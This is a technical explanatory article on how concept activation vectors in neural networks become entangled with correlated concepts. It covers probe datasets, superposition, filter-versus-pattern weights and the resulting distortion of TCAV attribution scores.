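# Entanglement of concept activation vectors: when a learned concept direction also encodes other concepts

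## What a concept activation vector is and when it is entangled

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the internal state of a neural network that represents a concept people have a word for, such as "striped" or "beard". To find it, researchers feed the network some inputs that contain the concept and some that do not, record the internal activations each input produces, and compute the direction that leads from the activations without the concept to those with it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique to measure how much a trained network's predictions depend on a concept, such as how much a prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes. The technique requires no retraining, and it works for concepts that were never among the network's labels. Researchers have applied it mostly to image classifiers, including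 networks that diagnose skin cancer.

A CAV is named after the concept its examples were chosen to show, but those examples can contain other concepts too. Most photographs of people in neckties show men, so a vector learned from them may also respond to beards. A CAV is entangled when it responds to a concept other than the one it is named after. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked whether entanglement or two related weaknesses affected their results.

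### From photographs to a vector

An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as zebra or fire engine. It computes these scores in layers, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer to produce its own. The numbers a layer produces for one photograph are its activations. If layer $l$ produces $m$ of them, they can serve as the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional space, called the activation space. We write $f_l(x)$ for the point that corresponds to input $x$. This space usually has many dimensions. Many layers in image networks have a grid of positions with a stack of channels at each position, and Kim and colleagues flatten all of these into one long vector, so a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels gives 100,352 dimensions.

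Suppose an analyst wants to find stripes in this space. The analyst gathers a probe dataset made up of a positive set of photographs of striped things and a negative set, typically of random photographs. The sets can be small. For the dumbbell class, Kim and colleagues collected only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst then runs every photograph through the network and records the activations at layer $l$, which gives two clouds of points.

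A linear probe is a classifier trained to separate the two clouds with a flat boundary. For an activation vector $a$ it computes $a \cdot v + b$, where $v$ is a list of $m$ weights, $b$ is a constant, and the dot product $a \cdot v$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. It classifies the input as "striped" when the total is above zero. The weight vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to length one, $v$ is the CAV, and a CAV obtained this way is called a classifier vector. A simpler method, which fails in different ways, gives a pattern vector, which is the mean activation of the positive set minus the mean activation of the negative set.

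Any photograph has a score $a \cdot v$ along the vector, and comparing photographs by how closely they match it can reveal what the vector encodes. Kim and colleagues learned a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits and ties.

### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

A vector that detects stripes does not yet tell the analyst whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. To find out, Kim and colleagues move the activations a tiny distance along the vector and watch the zebra score. Write $h_{l,k}(a)$ for the score of class $k$ that the rest of the network computes from the activations $a$ at layer $l$, and $v_C^l$ for the unit-length CAV of concept $C$. The directional derivative is

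$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives, for each of the $m$ activations, how fast the class score changes as that activation rises. Its dot product with the CAV is the rate of change in the concept's direction. If $S$ is positive for a zebra photograph, moving its activations a small step in the "striped" direction raises the network's zebra score.

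One photograph is thin evidence about a class, so the method counts over all of them. With $X_k$ for the set of inputs that belong to class $k$, the TCAV score (the letters stand for "testing with CAVs") is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[ S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \right] ,$$

where $N_k$ is the number of inputs in $X_k$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. If the derivative is positive for 87 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.87. Only the sign matters here, so a derivative barely above zero counts as much as a very large one. Vectors learned from random photographs tend to score about one half, and a significance test decides whether a concept's score differs enough from theirs to mean anything. In GoogleNet, a widely used image classifier, Kim and colleagues obtained the answers one would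 hope for, with "striped" important for zebras and "red" for fire engines.

Both formulas represent the concept only by its CAV, a list of $m$ numbers that the analyst has labeled "striped", and not by the photographs that defined the concept. If the list also encodes a second concept, the score for stripes will include any influence the second concept has.

### When a vector counts as entangled

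Nicolson and colleagues give entanglement a formal definition. Let $v_1$ be the CAV for a concept $c_1$. Take the probe dataset of another concept, $c_2$, and let $A_2^+$ and $A_2^-$ be the activations of its positive and negative sets at the same layer. Then $v_1$ is entangled with $c_2$ if and only if

$$a^+ \cdot v_1 > a^- \cdot v_1 \quad \text{for every } a^+ \in A_2^+ \text{ and every } a^- \in A_2^- .$$

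The vector for "striped" is entangled with "red" if every photograph containing something red scores higher on it than every photograph without. The definition is asymmetric, since the striped vector can respond to red even if the red vector does not respond to stripes. It also depends on which images represent $c_2$, here "red". If the red objects in those images are also striped, the striped vector will correctly score them highly for their stripes.

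Taken literally, the condition would count almost no learned vector as entangled. With 100 positive and 100 negative photographs, there are 10,000 pairs to compare, and a vector fails the condition if even one pair is in the wrong order. CAVs do not pass the equivalent test even for their own concept. Nicolson and colleagues note that the probes used to learn CAVs typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, another standard image classifier, using 50 positive and 50 negative photographs for each. All 148 probes separated their training photographs perfectly, which is easy when there are far more dimensions than examples. Their average accuracy on new photographs was 81%.

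What experimenters measure instead is a matter of degree. A vector is entangled with a second concept to the extent that inputs with that concept score higher along it, on average, than inputs without. The average difference has a convenient form. If $p_2$ is the pattern vector of $c_2$ and $v_1$ has length one, then

$$\underset{a \in A_2^+}{\mathrm{mean}}(a \cdot v_1) - \underset{a \in A_2^-}{\mathrm{mean}}(a \cdot v_1) = v_1 \cdot p_2 = \|p_2\| \cos(v_1, p_2) .$$

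When the second vector is a pattern vector, the cosine similarity of the two vectors therefore equals the difference in scores up to a scale factor. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. This is why researchers usually start checking for entanglement with a table of cosine similarities between CAVs, although the cosine is a looser guide to the difference in scores when both vectors are classifier vectors.

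Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adopt the cosine outright and call concepts entangled if their CAVs have similar orientations. For a set of $n$ concepts they also give each concept $i$ an orthogonality score,

$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(v_i, v_j)| ,$$

which is 1 for a vector perpendicular to all the others and 0 for one that lies along the same line as all of them. A vector whose cosines with three others are 0.6, −0.3 and 0 scores 0.7. The absolute value is there because a negative cosine is entanglement too. In networks that Nicolson and colleagues trained on images of coloured shapes, the vectors for red, green and blue had negative cosines with one another, so the red vector meant "not green" and "not blue" as well as "red".

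Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how much of a probe's accuracy may come from something other than its concept. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 photographs without a horse that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to tell these mistakes from other photographs without horses, so its training data included no horses, and tested whether it could detect real ones. Across the 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the similarity between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room, was 0.44.

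They conclude that a significant part of the probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. However, some of the similarity between the two vectors comes from the procedure itself, because the first probe was used to select the photographs that trained the second. The result also doesn't show where the overlap arose. The horse probe may have learned to detect the fields in its positive examples, or the network itself may represent cows and horses along similar directions.

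### Where the overlap comes from

A CAV can overlap with a second concept because of the probe dataset, the network, or the meaning of the concepts themselves, and a remedy that works for one of these causes can be useless or harmful for another.

The easiest cause of entanglement to understand is the probe dataset. When Nicolson and colleagues compared CAVs in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the vectors closest to "sidewalk" included those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Hedges look nothing like sidewalks, but many of the photographs in the hedge set showed a hedge beside a path or road. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, isolated the effect of the probe dataset in a skin-cancer classifier. They trained the network on images without any microscope artefact, then inserted a picture of a microscope lens into some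 of the melanoma images they used to probe it. Across nine such datasets, the correlation between microscope and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned to rely on the microscope, yet the importance that a linear probe assigned to it rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts they tested. The scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high across all nine datasets.

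A probe can appear to detect a concept that is absent from the activations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on a representation that did not contain the concept. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the concept's label was uncorrelated with the network's main task, and it rose as the correlation grew, because the probe could use the task feature instead of the concept. High dimensionality adds to the risk. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that with so many activations to choose from, a probe can find correlations that exist only by chance. The remedy in all of these cases is to change the examples. For example, adding hedges in open fields would weaken the link between "hedge" and "sidewalk" without any change to the network.

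Better photographs do not help when the network itself stores two concepts along overlapping directions. It might do so because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions with little interference between features if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input.

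Superposition causes interference, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe as a readout along one feature's direction also picking up overlapping features present in the same input. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.31. If an input contains the first feature and its neighbour, each at strength 1, a reading along the first direction returns 1.31. If it contains the neighbour alone, the reading is 0.31, although the first feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues found this pentagon when they trained a network to represent five sparse features in two dimensions.

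A CAV is also a linear readout, so it is subject to the same interference. Its direction can be tilted away from that of an interfering concept, but in a space crowded with concept directions it cannot be perpendicular to all the others. Shi and colleagues give the extreme case of two features that share a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a simple nonlinear step recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

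The overlapping concept may be unrelated to the one the analyst is looking for. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions, because they rarely interfered with each other. A striped vector could respond, positively or negatively, to something unrelated to stripes, and an analyst who checked it only against other textures would miss this. It is less certain how much of the overlap in large trained networks comes from superposition, since Elhage and colleagues worked with artificial data and say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

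Correlations in the training data also affect the layout. The toy networks placed features that always occurred together at right angles when there was room, side by side when there was less, and in a single merged direction when there was even less. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million stretches of text, and trained a network to compress each record into far fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Words that occur together received overlapping directions. This overlap helped the network rebuild the records because, for example, the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". Related words formed clear clusters when the network could use 200 numbers and weaker ones when it could use 800. The clusters returned when training included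 weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

If a network associates Christmas with December, its activations for Christmas examples would also encode December, even if the examples were flawless. The analyst therefore has to constrain the probe or analyse the correlated concepts together, rather than refine the examples.

The experiments that document entanglement often mix these two sources. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a synthetic dataset called Elements, whose images contain simple objects of various colours, shapes and textures. In the first version every combination was equally likely, in the second only triangles could be red, and in the third all triangles were red as well. The cosine similarity between the red and triangle vectors showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second, and in the third it was nearly as high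 as each concept's similarity with itself. But they generated the probe images from combinations that occur in each dataset, so wherever only triangles could be red, the positive set for "red" would have contained only triangles too. The rise in similarity therefore reflects both the network's training and the examples used to learn the vectors. Similarly, Erogullari and colleagues trained classifiers and learned CAVs on the same collection of celebrity faces. Their vectors for "beard" and "necktie" overlapped, though the two concepts are related only through the men who wear them.

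Some overlap between concept vectors is correct because the concepts themselves are related. The sky is often blue, and Nicolson and colleagues regard the two concepts as inherently linked, so a sky vector with no response to blue would leave out part of what skies look like. In their ImageNet network, the vectors nearest to "field" were those for "grass" and "earth". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for features in general, between incidental interference, which comes from limited space, and structural interference, which reflects real relations in the data. In its example, the features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane of their own, while heads and tails lie along a separate axis. Forcing the rock, paper and scissors features to be perpendicular would lose the information that they belong to one game.

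Kim and colleagues had already noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, give CAVs that are far from perpendicular. They made use of this by training a probe to distinguish examples of one concept from examples of the other. The probe gives a relative CAV, and a photograph's position along it shows which of the two concepts the photograph resembles more.

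## How correlated examples tilt the learned direction

In a probe dataset for "necktie", half of the photographs with a necktie might also show a beard, against a tenth of the photographs without one. A small model shows how far this imbalance turns the necktie vector towards beards. It writes the activations for one photograph as

$$a = t_1 u_1 + t_2 u_2 + \varepsilon ,$$

where $t_1$ is 1 if the photograph shows a necktie and 0 if it does not, and $t_2$ does the same for beards. The vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the directions in which the network represents the two concepts. The noise $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else in the photograph, and it averages to zero in both sets. A necktie vector that encoded nothing else would point along $u_1$. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use nearly the same model to work out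 how to train a network not to rely on a chosen concept. It is a simplification, since it assumes that a beard adds the same vector to the activations whether or not the man wears a necktie.

### The pattern vector and the co-occurrence gap

Let $p_+$ be the share of positive photographs that show a beard and $p_-$ the share of negative ones. The mean activation of the positive set is $u_1 + p_+ u_2$ and that of the negative set is $p_- u_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives the pattern vector

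$$p = u_1 + \Delta\, u_2 , \qquad \Delta = p_+ - p_- .$$

The number $\Delta$ is the co-occurrence gap. If beards appear in the same fraction of photographs in each set, for example half, the gap is zero and the vector points along $u_1$.

In the necktie example the gap is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the pattern vector has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.4^2} \approx 1.08$. Its cosine similarity with the beard direction is 0.4/1.08, or 0.37, and it points 22 degrees away from $u_1$. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions would reduce the noise but not this tilt.

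The tilt also depends on how strongly the network represents each concept. If $u_2$ were three times as long as $u_1$, the same gap of 0.4 would give a cosine of 0.77 with the beard direction, and the "necktie" vector would encode beards more than neckties. Small gaps also add up. With ten other concepts, all perpendicular to $u_1$ and to each other and each with a gap of 0.2, the vector would point 32 degrees away from $u_1$. Its cosine with each of the ten would be only 0.17, so the tilt would be easy to miss in a table of cosines.

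Erogullari and colleagues started from pattern vectors, so the overlap they found in celebrity faces is of this kind. Their vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were highly similar, and these features often occur in the same photographs.

### The classifier vector

For one type of probe, the model also gives an exact formula for the classifier vector. A least-squares probe chooses the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise the average of $(a \cdot w + b - t_1)^2$. Its weight vector points along

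$$w \propto B^{-1} p ,$$

where $p$ is the pattern vector and $B$ is the covariance of the activations within each set, averaged over the two sets. Multiplying by $B^{-1}$ shrinks the pattern vector along directions in which the activations vary for reasons unrelated to neckties.

Within either set $t_1$ is constant, so the activations vary only because of noise and beards. Suppose the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The variance of $t_2$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the positive set and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the negative set, which averages to $\omega = 0.17$. With perpendicular directions the variance is then $\sigma^2$ along $u_1$ and $\sigma^2 + \omega$ along $u_2$. Dividing each part of the pattern vector by its variance gives

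$$w \propto u_1 + \Delta\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \omega}\, u_2 .$$

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Cosine of the classifier vector with $u_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| very large | 0.37, as for the pattern vector |

Without noise, the probe gives beards no weight. The dataset contains bearded men without neckties and clean-shaven men with them, and a probe that used beards would misclassify these photographs. With noise, the necktie signal is harder to detect and a beard becomes useful evidence, because five in six of the photographs with beards also show a necktie. The tilted direction is therefore the best one for the probe's training task, which is to predict whether a photograph from this dataset is labeled "necktie".

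This suggests that a probe with plenty of clean data should tolerate a moderate correlation, and there is experimental support for this. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They oversampled certain combinations, such as positive sentiment with science, to make two concepts correlate. They trained probes on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well each probe's output tracked the true label in 1,007 test sentences. The probes' scores held steady until the correlation reached 0.5, which is above the 0.44 in the necktie example, and degraded beyond that.

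The formula assumes enough photographs to estimate the variance in every direction, but CAVs usually come from far smaller datasets. With 100 photographs and 2,048 dimensions, a probe can fit each photograph by its own noise. It can therefore memorise the bearded men without neckties one at a time instead of learning to ignore beards. Suppose the noise is equal and independent in all $m$ dimensions, and the probe takes the shortest weight vector that fits all $n$ photographs. The parts of $w$ along $u_1$ and $u_2$ are then roughly those the formula gives for an effective noise variance of $\sigma^2 m/n$. With 2,048 dimensions, 100 photographs and an actual noise variance of only 0.01, the effective variance is about 0.2, and the beard part grows from 2% to 22% of the size of the necktie part.

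Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained their probes in this regime. They used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of the label. They note that when such a probe separates its training photographs perfectly, as all of theirs did, and nothing restrains the weights, no finite set of weights is best and the weights keep growing during training. The direction of the weights then depends on the training algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, while Adam, a common alternative, produces markedly different weights.

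### An L2 penalty acts like added noise

The usual restraint is an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda \|w\|^2$ to the quantity the probe minimises and so favours small weights. A least-squares probe with this penalty is called ridge regression. Its weights are

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(a, t_1) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations over the whole probe dataset and $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding independent noise of variance $\lambda$ to every activation would change $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma + \lambda I$ and leave the covariance with the label alone, so it would give the same weights. Fel and colleagues cite this equivalence as a known result.

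In the formula for the tilt, $\sigma^2$ therefore becomes $\sigma^2 + \lambda$. A probe trained on noise-free activations with a penalty of 0.25 has a cosine of 0.23 with the beard direction, the same as an unpenalized probe trained on activations with a noise variance of 0.25. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a penalty of 1, the cosine rises to 0.33. As the penalty grows, the direction of the ridge vector approaches that of the pattern vector. Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs, which find the boundary with the widest margin) approach the same limit when the two sets are the same size.

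The effect of a given penalty weight depends on the number of photographs, because many formulas, including the ridge regression that Erogullari and colleagues describe, add up the errors over all photographs instead of averaging them. A weight of 1 then corresponds to an added noise variance of $1/n$, which is 0.01 for 100 photographs and about 0.03 for 30. Using the same weight for every concept therefore penalises the smallest datasets most.

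Analysts add an L2 penalty because it helps a probe classify new photographs when there are few examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues leave it out because, they say, it is equivalent to assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution, and nobody knows how concept directions are distributed. Most CAVs, however, come from SVMs that use the penalty.

### When the two directions overlap

So far $u_1$, the necktie direction, and $u_2$, the beard direction, have been perpendicular. Suppose instead that they are 60 degrees apart, and take the noise-free case first. The probe still has to give a man with a necktie the same score whether or not he has a beard, which requires $w \cdot u_2 = 0$. In the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$, the vector perpendicular to $u_2$ on the necktie side is 30 degrees from $u_1$.

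<br>

The co-occurrence gap does not contribute to this. When half the examples in each set have beards, the gap is zero, but the noise-free classifier vector is still 30 degrees from $u_1$. The pattern vector then points exactly along $u_1$. With a gap of 0.4, the pattern vector is 16 degrees from $u_1$, and its cosine with $u_2$ is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for $u_1$ itself.

Whether the classifier vector is entangled depends on what the analyst does with it. As a detector it is clean, since a beard does not change its score. But written in terms of the two concept directions, the unit vector is

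$$w = 1.15\, u_1 - 0.58\, u_2 .$$

Moving a photograph's activations along the learned necktie direction adds some necktie and removes half as much beard. The directional derivative behind the TCAV score measures the effect of that move, so it includes the effect of beards with the sign reversed. If beards raise the class's score and neckties have no effect on it, the derivative will be negative, and neckties will appear to lower the class's score.

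With noise or a penalty, the classifier vector for any angle between the directions is

$$w \propto u_1 + \left[\Delta - k\,(c + \Delta)\right] u_2 , \qquad k = \frac{\omega}{\omega + \sigma^2 + \lambda} ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between $u_1$ and $u_2$. At 60 degrees and a gap of 0.4, the number in brackets rises from −0.5 without noise to 0.4 with a great deal of it. It passes through zero when noise and penalty add up to about 0.21, and there the classifier vector points exactly along $u_1$, because the two errors happen to cancel. The probe's accuracy gives no sign of it.

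### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced this problem before CAVs existed. Researchers often read the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings as a map of where a mental process takes place. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data, and distinguish it from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. They warn that a surgeon who used the filter to decide which tissue to spare could cut in the wrong place.

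Their simplest example has two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first, although it records none of the brain signal. In another example, only the first sensor's average differs between two conditions, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The best classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone.

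The 60-degree case works the same way, with the beard in place of the heartbeat. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives the two conditions that a concept's filter must meet in such a model. The filter's dot product with the concept's direction must equal 1, and the filter must be perpendicular to the direction of the distractor, which is whatever else varies in the activations.

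Haufe and colleagues also proved that a filter can be converted into a pattern. For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma w$, the covariance of the data times the weight vector. They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. Before conversion, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, compared with 0.65 for an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, and 0.76 for an L2 penalty. After conversion, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

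The L2 penalty turns a filter towards the pattern. This helped in the simulation because the distractor varied independently of the label, so the gap $\Delta$ was zero and the pattern was right. Converting a filter to its pattern also gives the right direction only when the gap is zero. For a least-squares probe, the converted direction $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between activations and label, which is proportional to $u_1 + \Delta u_2$. Converting the necktie probe would therefore restore the whole 0.37.

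Fel and colleagues prefer patterns to filters for controlling what a network relies on, and they assume that the unwanted concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used to find its direction. Under that assumption, their argument is strong. When the concept changes, the activations move along the pattern, so a network's output is unaffected by the concept only if its gradient is perpendicular to the pattern. Deleting the filter direction from the activations disables one detector, but a new linear probe can still find the concept, whereas deleting the pattern direction removes everything a linear probe could use. They tested directions between the filter and the pattern on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and results improved steadily as the direction approached the pattern.

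They find the same division between filters and patterns in sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations using a small number of active features. The encoder, which computes a feature's strength, acts as a filter and tilts away from other features that often occur with that feature. The decoder, which writes the feature back into the activations, acts as a pattern and does not tilt.

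### Pattern and classifier vectors compared

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to CAVs and gave the pattern vector its name. They proved that predicting the activations from the label, instead of the label from the activations, yields the difference between the two means. They also showed that a classifier vector depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the pattern vector by 1,000 and divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000.

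They created pairs of images with and without a concept and took the difference in activations as the true direction, then compared the vectors with it. The concepts were a timestamp added to photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and a body part of the cartoon birds in FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern vector was closer to the true direction than the vector from an SVM. The SVM's vector was better at telling images with the concept from images without it, as expected of a filter.

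They then checked TCAV scores on ten classes of cartoon bird, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, with all other parts chosen at random. A network can only recognise these classes by the defining part, so the score should be as far from one half as possible. Pattern vectors gave such scores in all three networks they trained. Classifier vectors gave scores closer to one half in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and matched the pattern vectors in ResNet18. Because the other parts were random, the co-occurrence gap was near zero, which is the condition under which pattern vectors do best.

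Their largest experiment used the vectors to repair networks. They put the timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in the skin dataset and brightened 20% of the X-rays from one age group, so that the networks learned these artefacts as shortcuts. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along the artefact's CAV, added the artefact to every test image and measured accuracy. They did the same for the plasters in some of the original skin photographs.

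| Artefact | Network | Accuracy without repair | With the best of four classifier vectors | With the pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| | ResNet18 | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| Brightness | VGG16 | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| | ResNet18 | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| Plaster | VGG16 | 75% | 78% | 79% |
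| | ResNet18 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 82% | 82% | 79% |

The pattern vector works clearly better than the classifier vectors on the timestamp, and on brightness in two of the three networks. It makes almost no difference on the plasters, the only artefact the researchers did not insert themselves. Pahde and colleagues point out that plasters had little effect on ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 even before the repair. In ResNet18, repairing the timestamp with the pattern vector also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, while the classifier vectors lowered it by two points at most.

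For brightness in ResNet18, the one case where the pattern vector clearly did worse, they suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artefact's direction. This would be the same tilt as in the necktie example. All the brightened X-rays came from one age group, so a pattern vector for brightness could also have picked up how bones look at that age, and penalising it would penalise useful evidence. They leave separating correlated concept directions to future work, and recommend classifier vectors for detecting concepts.

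### When two concepts always occur together

Suppose every man with a necktie in the probe dataset has a beard, and no one else does. Then $t_2 = t_1$ in every photograph, and the model becomes

$$a = t_1 (u_1 + u_2) + \varepsilon .$$

The gap is 1, and beards no longer vary within either set, so $\omega = 0$. At any noise level, the pattern vector and the classifier vector both point along $u_1 + u_2$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular, both vectors have a cosine of 0.71 with each of them.

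No other method does better, because the data do not determine the necktie direction. Suppose one network with two-dimensional activations represents neckties along the horizontal axis and beards along the vertical one, and another does the reverse. In both, the positive photographs scatter around the point (1, 1) and the negative ones around (0, 0). Any method therefore receives the same data from both networks and returns the same vector, which cannot be the necktie direction in both. More photographs of the same kind would not help, and neither would knowing that the necktie and beard directions are perpendicular and equally long, since that is true of both networks.

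Mueller and colleagues make the same point about complete correlation, and add that in theory a couple of examples with only one of the two concepts are enough to separate them. In the noise-free model, a single clean-shaven man with a necktie would be enough, because his activations would be $u_1$ itself. Noise makes such examples much less useful. With beards in 99% of the positive photographs and 1% of the negative ones, and a noise variance of 0.25, the classifier vector's cosine with the beard direction is still 0.69.

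One method in the experiment seems to escape the limit. Sparse autoencoders trained on the differences between the activations of paired sentences scored steadily up to a correlation of 1.0. The proof that this method can recover concepts relies on an extra assumption, that few concepts change between the two sentences of a pair. A list of photographs labelled "necktie" or "no necktie" does not provide such pairs.

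According to Haufe and colleagues, signals in brain recordings may be correlated because two processes are naturally active together or because a badly designed experiment triggered them together. They note that data analysis cannot tell these cases apart. Likewise, if every necktie in a probe dataset appears with a beard, the activations alone do not show whether the network links the two or the photographs were collected that way.

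## How an entangled vector distorts class attributions

Suppose beards raise an image classifier's score for Santa Claus and neckties have no effect on it. An analyst tests whether neckties matter using the tilted necktie vector $u_1 + 0.4\,u_2$, the pattern vector for a co-occurrence gap of 0.4. The analyst will find that neckties count in favour of Santa Claus in every photograph of him.

Write $e_1 = \nabla h \cdot u_1$ for the effect on the Santa score of a small step in the necktie direction, and $e_2 = \nabla h \cdot u_2$ for the effect of a small step in the beard direction. The tilted vector has length 1.08, so its directional derivative is

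$$S = \frac{e_1 + 0.4\, e_2}{1.08} .$$

| Effect of neckties $e_1$ | Effect of beards $e_2$ | Derivative along the tilted vector | TCAV score for "necktie" | True influence of neckties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | none |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.19 | 1 | negative |
| 1 | −3 | −0.19 | 0 | positive |

In the second row, neckties lower the Santa score, but the TCAV score is at its maximum, which wrongly indicates that they raise it. The sign is wrong whenever the effects of neckties and beards have opposite signs and the effect of neckties is less than 0.4 times as large as that of beards.

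When neckties have no effect, a much smaller tilt is enough to give a TCAV score of 1. With a co-occurrence gap of 0.01, the derivative in the first row falls to 0.01 but is still positive for every photograph. Kim and colleagues noted that a different metric could account for the derivative's size, but they used only the sign because it makes the score easy to interpret.

In most layers the effects differ from photograph to photograph, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose the effect of neckties is normally distributed over the Santa photographs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, while the effect of beards is always 1. A vector along $u_1$ would score 0.5, which Pahde and colleagues take to mean minimal influence. The vector with a gap of 0.4 scores 0.98, and one with a gap of 0.1 scores 0.69. In a layer with no nonlinear step after it, the gradient is the same for every input,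 so a single CAV always scores 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their TCAV analysis.

The same problem can make a medical classifier seem to rely on an artefact that it ignores, such as the microscope lens that Rane and colleagues inserted into their probe images.

### What the significance test rules out

Any two sets of photographs give a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore added a significance test, in which they train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random photographs, and compute a TCAV score for each run. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one GoogleNet layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

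According to Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, the published code for the method differs slightly from the paper. It compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs learned from random photographs instead of with a fixed 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues use this version, training 30 CAVs per concept and accepting the concept if a t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p value below 0.01. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) says the t-test is meant to ensure that the measured effect is not random variation.

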